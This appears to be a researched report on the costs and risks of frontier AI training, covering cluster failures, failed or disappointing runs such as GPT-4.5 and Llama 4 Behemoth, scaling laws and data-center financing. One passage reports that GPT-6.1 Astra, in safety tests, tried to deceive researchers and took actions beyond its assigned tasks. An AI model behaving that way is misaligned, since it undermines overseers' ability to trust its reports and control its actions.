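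A single run on a million GPUs would lose a larger share of its time to these incidents. With one about every two hours, one-hour recoveries would take up a third of the time, and ten-minute restarts about 8%. Ordinary interruptions would still be a much bigger problem at that size. Restarting only the affected replica would help with both kinds of problem.

A larger cluster is more likely to contain a slow GPU at any given time. Suppose each GPU, or its link, has one 72-minute slowdown every five years. A cluster of 16,384 would then contain at least one slow GPU 36% of the time, and a cluster of 100,000 would contain one 94% of the time. But slowdowns overlap, and a run goes at roughly the speed of its slowest GPU, so ten slow GPUs don't make it ten times slower. Beyond a certain size, adding GPUs therefore adds little further slowdown, unless the added GPUs have worse faults.

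Hidden errors therefore make training at today's scale more expensive but do not prevent it, as long as operators keep looking for them. Their effect on model quality is the least certain part. An error that has no visible effect on the training loss could still make a frontier model slightly worse, and nobody is likely to pay for a second, fault-free run to check.

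## Training runs that failed or disappointed, and what they cost

A training run can fail even if the company repairs every fault in its cluster. The model may stop learning properly, or it may turn out not to be worth releasing.

### Four ways to lose a run

| What goes wrong | How the company finds out | When | What it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infrastructure breaks down | The run keeps crashing, or goes much more slowly than planned | Minutes for a crash, days for low speed | Nearly everything, from the last checkpoint |
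| Learning diverges | The loss jumps, or stops falling as predicted | Hours to weeks after the cause | The work up to the last healthy checkpoint, unless the model's design is at fault |
| The model is hardly better than smaller ones | Tests of the finished model | After months | The weights, for further training or for teaching smaller models |
| The model is too expensive to serve (run for users) | Estimates from its size, then customers' reaction to the price | Partly before training, fully after release | The weights, for the same purposes |

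Infrastructure trouble rarely destroys a model, because the checkpoints survive. It ends a run only if the cluster works so badly that finishing would take too long or cost too much.

Divergence can do more damage. Lockwood warns that a run with a trillion weights may look stable early on and then go irrecoverably wrong because of odd data, the model's design or the hardware. The warning signs are unreliable. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a recorded discussion of that model's training in which an OpenAI researcher estimated that when things looked really bad, they turned out fine about half the time. A team that stops at every bad sign will therefore throw away good runs, but waiting may waste weeks on a ruined one. If engineers notice the problem on day 30 and the model was still healthy on day 20, they lose ten days, or possibly all thirty if the design caused it.

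Poor performance is the hardest failure to catch early. Researchers may not know how well a model performs until the end of a run that takes months, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). By then the company has paid for nearly all the computing.

### What an abandoned run costs

The computing cost of a run is:

> cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

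Large buyers seldom publish what they pay, but one contract allows an estimate. In *TPUv7*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) put Anthropic's deal to rent 600,000 of Google's Ironwood chips at $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. If the contract lasts four to five years, their figure for the useful life of a GPU cluster, each chip costs $1.60 to $2.00 an hour. They estimate that these chips cost up to 30% less than Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system. At the full 30%, a Blackwell GPU would cost roughly $2.30 to $2.90 an hour.

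At $2.50 an hour, a run on 100,000 GPUs that the company abandons would cost:

> after one week: 100,000 × 168 × $2.50 = $42 million
>
> after three months (90 days): 100,000 × 2,160 × $2.50 = $540 million

These prices come from a long contract signed in late 2025, and a company renting for only a few months would probably pay more. Each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds about $17 million to the first figure and $216 million to the second.

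The result is in line with what executives have said. *The $19.6 billion pivot*, an article in Fortune (Kahn, 2025), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training a model of GPT-5's size or larger could cost as much as $1 billion in rented computing. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 200,000 GPUs for a little under three months.

The formula leaves out salaries, preliminary test runs, and what the GPUs could have done instead. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, a publication about AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the size of GPT-4's by the usual estimate, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up about half the company's GPUs for three months, since OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.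 If a run of that size had failed, OpenAI would have lost three months of other research on those GPUs as well as the money.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, is the best-documented disappointment. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 (republished by NDTV) that OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September and that the model had missed its targets. Two unnamed people said it did badly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. They also said it improved on existing models by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

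Kahn reports that two former employees said OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI carried out at least two large training runs for the model, each lasting several months, and that the results fell short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI has not confirmed either claim, and its reply to Kahn didn't address whether the model had been too weak for the name GPT-5.

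OpenAI gave its own account of the engineering in the 2025 discussion. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, covers more of that discussion than Lockwood does. The project took about two years and involved hundreds of people, and preparations began about a year before training. OpenAI had to train across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Failures were frequent early in the run, when the hardware was new, but much rarer later.

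OpenAI started the run with unsolved problems because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. At one point, the software that tracked progress predicted that training would take about two years. Nesov estimates the cluster size for this generation at 100,000 GPUs. Running that many for two years at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost over $4 billion. Engineers fixed several problems while training continued, and the run sped up enough to finish.

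One bug caused a crash only once every hundred to thousand steps. If a step took 20 seconds, as on Meta's largest cluster, that would be once every half hour to five or six hours. Hardware fails about that often on a cluster this size, so a software bug could easily be mistaken for a hardware failure. The bug seems to have been in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. When the team voted on the likely cause, this explanation got the fewest votes. Fixing the bug also solved several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

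None of this ended the run, and OpenAI's staff said that users liked GPT-4.5 much more than the staff had expected. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". On launch day, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025) that the model was proof that scaling could continue. You is much less favorable and believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

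The name "4.5" is weak evidence of failure because it also fits the planned increase. OpenAI's researchers said in the discussion that each whole number in the GPT series stood for roughly a hundredfold increase, and that they were aiming for tenfold this time, which is half a step on a logarithmic scale. But OpenAI could have chosen the name after seeing the results, and the former employees' account could still be right.

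OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4.1, which replaced it, cost $2 per million input tokens. Fortune (2025) reported at GPT-4.5's launch that it cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, and that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers long term.

Lockwood uses the price of GPT-4.5 to estimate how many GPUs it took to run one copy. GPT-4o probably fitted on one server with eight GPUs, and GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much for input, which suggests about 120 GPUs. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same profit margin on both models. Output cost ten times as much as GPT-4o's in Lockwood's comparison, which would suggest 80 GPUs instead.

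OpenAI told developers in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was similar or better in key areas "at a much lower cost" (*OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*). A notice on OpenAI's developer forum gives the shutdown date as July 14, 2025, less than five months after GPT-4.5 launched.

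Lockwood writes that the public could no longer use GPT-4.5 after that, but this was true only of the API. Paying ChatGPT users had access in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the model's retirement for June 27. They may have lost access for a while in between, because *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI notes from August 2025 that list GPT-4.5 among the models to retire when GPT-5 launched.

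OpenAI's run therefore produced a usable model, but it was too expensive for most purposes and, at least for coding, little or no better than smaller models.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 and said it was still training the model. Lockwood's *Llama 4* reports that Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, uses 288 billion of them for each token, and trained on 32,000 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens. Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and math tests, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*.

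Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal the reasons for the delay. According to Capital Brief's summary of that report, Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later. Training problems had held back its performance, and engineers struggled to make it much better. Some people at Meta doubted that the improvement over earlier models justified a release. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta never publicly committed to a date. Lockwood says Meta eventually abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

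Meta hasn't published the cost, but the size of the run gives an estimate. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use:

> 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and Patel and colleagues give 30% of that peak as a rule of thumb for training. At that speed, the run would need about 48 million GPU-hours, or two months on 32,000 GPUs. At $2.50 an hour, it would cost about $120 million.

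Hardware failures probably didn't cause the disappointment. The 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe may well have been Behemoth, which ran on the same number of GPUs. They also mention a model with 2 trillion weights, and their list of interruptions covers about 74 days, close to the two months estimated for Behemoth. If the job was Behemoth, Meta lost only 3% to 5% of the run to interruptions and still didn't release the model.

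### Later cases

OpenAI's trouble with pre-training continued after GPT-4.5. In November 2025, The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that some improvements had stopped working when OpenAI scaled up the model during GPT-5's development. OpenAI was preparing another model, code-named Shallotpeat, to fix faults in its pre-training. The Information described pre-training as an area where OpenAI had recently struggled.

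Patel and colleagues went further that month, claiming that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The qualifier "widely deployed" matters because OpenAI did complete GPT-4.5 and offer it to paying customers. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the claim.

By March 2026 OpenAI had reportedly finished pre-training a model code-named Spud. Altman told staff to expect a "very strong model" within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. In August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in another SemiAnalysis article, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model.

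The same article says that Google quietly canceled Gemini 3.5 Pro. It cites industry talk that the model was only about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was by then more than eight months old. The account is plausible but strongly opinionated. Kan and colleagues also put Google's chance of catching up with the leaders at basically zero. Google later released Gemini 4, and one version scored above the company's own trend, as Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

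xAI missed its planned end-of-2025 launch for Grok 5, which doesn't necessarily mean the model failed. R&D World suggests that Grok 5 could mark the peak of "naïve scaling", but it gives no cause for the delay, and the size it quotes, 6 trillion weights, is a rumor.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026), and the loss has no known engineering cause. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In the tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal's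 reporting (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The cost of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't public and may have been modest. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra, so it probably trained an existing model further rather than pre-training a new one. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 were built on the same pre-trained model, OpenAI lost a few weeks and some of the training done after pre-training.

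### How companies reduce the risk

Before a large run, companies train much smaller models with the same design and data. These tests are useful because a model's loss usually falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. A common form is:

> loss = E + k × C^(−a)

Here *C* is the training compute, *E* is the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach, and researchers fit *E*, *k* and *a* to the results of the small runs. They then predict the loss of a larger run, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that *E* is 1.50 and that runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP reach losses of 2.00, 1.90 and 1.82. The part of the loss above 1.50 shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.50 to 0.40 to 0.32. If that pattern holds, a run of 10^26 FLOP should end at a loss of about 1.70.

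The curve also helps developers choose a design. A change that lowers the loss at 10^22 FLOP but has less effect at 10^23 and almost none at 10^24 isn't worth including in the big run. OpenAI did this kind of check before GPT-4.5, along with several "very large de-risking runs". Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said a company should be sure of its methods before committing to a large run.

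Testing in stages costs little compared with a failed run. If each test is ten times the size of the one before, and the largest is a tenth of the final run, one full series adds about 11% to the final run's compute. For the $540 million run above, that would be $60 million. In practice, companies spend more because they compare many designs.

Small tests can't rule out every problem. The improvements that reportedly failed during GPT-5's development may have worked well in smaller models, and some hardware and software faults appear only on the full cluster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2024 that scaling laws are observed regularities, "not laws of the universe", and might not continue.

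A scaling law also predicts a model's loss rather than its usefulness. OpenAI's researchers said lower loss had made GPT-4.5 better in ways nobody had foreseen, such as its grasp of nuance. A model can therefore match its predicted loss and still disappoint people who wanted better code. The measured loss can also mislead if the test text resembles the training data, because a model that has merely memorized more will seem more capable. OpenAI's researchers avoid this by testing models on the company's own unpublished code.

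Shorter runs are another precaution. Lockwood looked at a couple of dozen recent production runs and found that most companies seemed to train medium-sized models for hours or days rather than huge ones for months. A job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could in principle take three days on 100,000. If it diverged halfway through, the company would find out after a day and a half instead of two weeks. It would have wasted the same number of GPU-hours, but far less of its researchers' time. But every interruption would idle ten times as many GPUs.

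### Whether failures are becoming more common

Runs also failed before clusters reached their present size. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI had scrapped a model called Arrakis by the middle of 2023. They called it a rare setback, but outsiders can't tell how rare such setbacks are, because companies usually say nothing about models they don't release.

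Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarizes several reports of disappointing models from late 2024. Besides Orion, Bloomberg covered a new version of Gemini that fell short of Google's expectations. It also reported that Claude 3.5 Opus did better in tests than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Three leading companies were having difficulty at once, so a shared cause, such as a shortage of good training data, seemed likely.

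But two of the three companies recovered. A year later, Patel and colleagues called Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the two best models in the world. In an internal memo that The Decoder describes, Altman praised Google's recent work, especially in pre-training.

The known cases are too few to show whether the failure rate has changed. There were perhaps three in 2024 and a similar number in 2026, and they include delays, cancellations and a model that OpenAI did release. Companies also train more models now, and more reporters cover those companies, so the number of known failures could rise even if each run had become less likely to fail.

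Failed training runs have almost certainly become more expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, so a run abandoned at the same stage wastes 3.5 times as much money as it would have a year earlier. But spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so one failed run still uses about the same share of each company's compute budget.

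## What larger clusters cost and how long they take to build

A company can pay for a training run over a few months, but somebody has to pay for the cluster before the run starts. The cluster is then used for years, both for many training runs and for serving customers. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, including the building and the network. If it lasts four to five years, a three-month run uses 5% or 6% of its life, so the run's share of the purchase price is about $250 million.

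The difference is just as large at today's biggest sites, which builders measure by their power supply. *Ben Cottier*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's work, puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. Epoch AI's cost model spreads this over the useful life of the equipment and adds running costs such as electricity and maintenance, for a total of $8.5 billion a year. A three-month run on the whole site would cost about $2.1 billion, an eighteenth of the price of building it. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the chips stayed useful for three years and $7 billion if they stayed useful for seven.

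AI companies can avoid the up-front payment by renting. OpenAI uses sites owned by Oracle and Microsoft, and Anthropic uses sites owned by Amazon and xAI. But the owner still has to pay the $38 billion and will want a long contract in return.

### The cost of each generation

Nesov made these estimates in 2025, so the last two rows were forecasts:

| Year | Training system | Speed, in H100 equivalents | Cost to build |
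|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7,200 | no estimate |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 million | $22–35 billion |
| 2028 | a successor on the same trend | 15 million | $140–150 billion |

The forecast of the Abilene site's size was good. Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, expects the site to reach about 1 million H100 equivalents in November 2026.

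Nesov's cost estimate looks too low. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts include cooling, which leaves a little over one gigawatt for the servers. At $38 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $40 billion to $46 billion. The top of Nesov's range would cover roughly the computing hardware alone.

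Loans for Anthropic's expansion give a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for just over a gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion for buildings that will hold 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Adding the cost per gigawatt of each gives about $45 billion. The Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, was cheaper, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which relays Epoch AI's data.

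Nesov's 2024 figure may also be low. Epoch AI puts the hardware cost of the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster at nearly $10 billion. If that covers all 200,000 of the cluster's GPUs, the hardware alone cost about $50,000 per GPU, more than Nesov's $45,000 for all costs. If the figures for both generations are too low by a similar proportion, the growth between them, 2.35-fold a year, could still be about right.

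### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Part of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. The product of these two rates is 5.2, close to the observed growth.

The same growth can also be divided by what the money buys. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that leading AI clusters had 1.6 times as many chips each year, and that each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Training runs, meanwhile, became 1.4 times as long:

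> 1.6 (more chips) × 1.6 (faster chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) ≈ 3.6

This falls short of five. Companies may have made up the rest by giving the largest run a bigger share of their chips, by training on several clusters at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or by using less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The figures also cover different periods. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and multiplying that by 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.6. The 3.3 is uncertain because it rests on only ten records, several set by the same sites. When Epoch AI varied the data within its margins of error, the growth estimate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

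Most of the recent growth in the largest site's computing power came from making the site physically bigger. The record for power capacity doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips that do more computing per watt contribute a further factor of 1.4 a year.

### Why runs longer than nine months don't pay

A company could train for two years on the cluster it already has. But the model would then depend on two-year-old methods and chips, and a competitor that started later could overtake it.

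Suppose that a company has fixed a release date and must decide how long before it to start training. Starting *T* years early gives *T* years of computing, but with methods and chips that are *T* years old at release. If the two together improve at a rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to:

> T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year better methods make training three times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. The rate *g* is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, so the best run lasts 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months.

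By the same formula, a run can be a few months shorter or longer than the best length and still achieve almost as much. Six-month and twelve-month runs each achieve 94% as much as a run of the best length, while a three-month run achieves 67% and an eighteen-month run 70%. A company therefore gains little by extending a run from six months to nine, and it loses three months of using the chips for something else. The best length depends on how fast methods improve. If training became six times as efficient each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run would last less than six months, and if it became only twice as efficient, the best run would last a year.

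If current trends continue, the longest training runs will reach the length limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's 90% range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs, but at the growth rates since 2020, their share is closer to a fifth, so the slowdown should be modest.

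Companies can respond by using more chips, either in bigger clusters or across several distant sites. Epoch AI also thinks engineers could add new chips to a run already under way, so a long run wouldn't have to rely only on the chips it started with. Clusters would still have to grow faster than they do now to keep training compute growing fivefold a year.

### The lead-time argument

Clusters may instead grow more slowly, because bigger ones take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI set out this argument in 2025, with estimates of how long a company must wait at each level of investment:

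| Investment | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rented GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | its own GPUs | about half a year |
| about $3 billion | a new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data center, and perhaps a power plant | 2–3 years |
| about $30 billion | major upgrades to chip factories | about 2 years |
| about $300 billion | new chip factories | 4–5 years |

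Long waits matter mainly if investors don't commit all the money at the start. Epoch AI argues that they won't, because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, and a mistake would cost trillions of dollars. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the new models are on sale, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next increase. Longer projects delay each of these decisions and so slow the whole sequence.

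Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or about 2035 with those longer lead times. Epoch AI's term "trillion-dollar cluster" refers to all the computing capacity the company uses, not one machine. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars would pay for about 23 gigawatts. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI forecasts that all US AI data centers together will need 20 to 30 gigawatts in late 2027.

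The five-year delay is the weakest part of the argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases. If each increase added only a single year, the delay would be less than two years, so most of the five years must come from delays that build on each other. Epoch AI is more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, and acknowledges that the true effect might be half as large.

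Spending has since grown faster than the argument assumed. OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year. If its stock of computing capacity grew at that rate from $15 billion in 2025, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029.

Construction has also been quick. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt data center in about 2.1 years, near the bottom of the range in the table, and they can start using part of the site before the rest is finished. Meta's Prometheus went from no working computers in September 2025 to the equivalent of 410,000 H100s in January 2026 and about a million in October, according to Epoch AI. Abilene had an eighth of its capacity running more than a year before it was due to reach the equivalent of a million H100s. xAI was the fastest builder. It reports in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after others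 had told it to expect 24 months. It then doubled the cluster in another 92 days.

These figures cover only construction, so the full lead time is longer. Epoch AI counts from when workers visibly begin to clear the land or when a permit shows that construction has begun. By then the company has already found a site, arranged the power and raised at least some of the money.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was one of the slow projects in the original argument, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site, though Meta may still be expanding it after that. However, Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, until the second half of 2027. A year or more without a new record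 is what we would expect if the argument were right, but Epoch AI expects the record to return to its trend around the start of 2028, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, are due. So far, this looks more like uneven growth than a lasting slowdown.

### How single runs can keep growing

Epoch AI notes that lead times limit a company's total computing capacity, but a training run uses only part of it. In 2025, Epoch AI thought the largest runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of that capacity.

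The largest training run can't keep growing faster than the company's total computing capacity for long. If capacity grows 2.2-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, the run's share of capacity rises about 2.3-fold a year. A run that used a tenth of the company's chips would need nearly a quarter after one year and about half after two, leaving only about half for experiments and customers.

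Companies don't seem to be near that point. Nesov calculates that Abilene could train a model with 4×10^27 FLOP in three and a half months. That is about four times Nesov's guess for the leading models of 2026, and eight times the largest run Epoch AI knew of in July. That fourfold margin would let training compute keep growing fivefold a year for about ten months, even if nobody built a larger cluster.

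The leading AI companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI has disclosed a power capacity that Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is about 8% of the 20.2 million the industry had sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity could therefore grow faster than chip production for some years if it can outbid other buyers.

### Nesov's projected slowdown

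Nesov argues that money, rather than time, could limit the growth of training systems. From GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to Abilene in 2026, the speed of the largest systems rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved about 1.4-fold a year, and bigger budgets account for the rest. Nesov considers $140 billion for the 2028 system borderline plausible. Continuing at the same pace would require about $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

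If budgets stop growing, only the improvement in value for money remains. The speed of training systems would rise about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050:

> ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

Some of the inputs may be too pessimistic, but correcting them changes little. If value for money improves 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI's newer figure has it, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would probably shrink if demand stopped rising. Nesov replied that removing those margins might cut the cost of a cluster by about 62%, which shortens the increase by less than three years. Another commenter started from chip production instead of budgets and expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year after the boom. At that rate the increase takes 17 years,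 still nearly three times as long as the first.

Nesov's later forecast has model size growing more slowly. Even in its slower stage, model size grows tenfold in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year. At 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years.

The projection depends much more on when budgets stop growing. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth through 2030. If they are right, total budgets will level off even earlier than Nesov assumed, but one $140 billion system would be affordable, at about an eighth of a year's spending. A $770 billion system would take about two-thirds, so Nesov's doubts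 about 2030 still seem justified.

But analysts have underestimated this spending before. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Their forecasts may flatten after 2027 only because they are reluctant to predict another doubling.

Revenue is the best reason to doubt that budgets will level off so soon. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Revenue at this level can't pay for $770 billion systems, but it would be enough after a few more years of growth, even at a much slower rate. Nesov's slowdown applies only if the companies don't succeed commercially in time, and by late 2026 that failure was much less certain than it had been a year earlier.

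Even if Nesov is right about budgets, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, according to one commenter, who argues that companies take time to learn how to use new computing capacity well. The same commenter expects a shortage of chip factories around 2028, which could slow growth even if money were unlimited.

### Where the money comes from

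Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. It expected spending to overtake cash flow around the third quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this had happened by the end of October.

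The amounts are very large. The four biggest spenders put $413 billion into capital projects in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, Quartz (2026) reports. For 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. Free cash flow, in the last column below, is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending:

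| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | When Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash flow | Free cash flow by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | around the second quarter of 2026 | negative over 12 months |
| Alphabet | about $200 billion | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | third quarter of 2028 | no negative figure reported |
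| Meta | $130–145 billion | third quarter of 2027 | negative |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, crossed the line about three quarters early, and Meta about a year early. Oracle had crossed it before June and expects negative free cash flow until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a data center up front but records the cost over the data center's useful life. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter even though its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow. According to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), it covered the difference by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. In June, it had already announced an $84.8 billion stock sale. *Alphabet’s Google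 Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027.

The same five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including about $1.3 trillion of leases, according to a Bloomberg count reported by 凤凰网. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and the total includes items unrelated to AI, such as content licenses, so only part of it is for AI spending in the next few years. But these commitments make it harder for the companies to cut back quickly.

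Investors became nervous about AI spending in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after it announced its third-quarter results, partly because its search business was growing slowly, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Quiroz-Gutierrez links such fears to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies.

Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock and may make lenders more cautious, but they don't directly stop construction.

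### Whether lenders will keep paying

Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, citing Anthropic as its main evidence. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent or promised to lend nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, has agreed to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

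This guarantee lowers the interest rate. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. Google has made a similar promise for five new data centers, where it will cover part of the rent if Anthropic's landlord, Fluidstack, can't pay.

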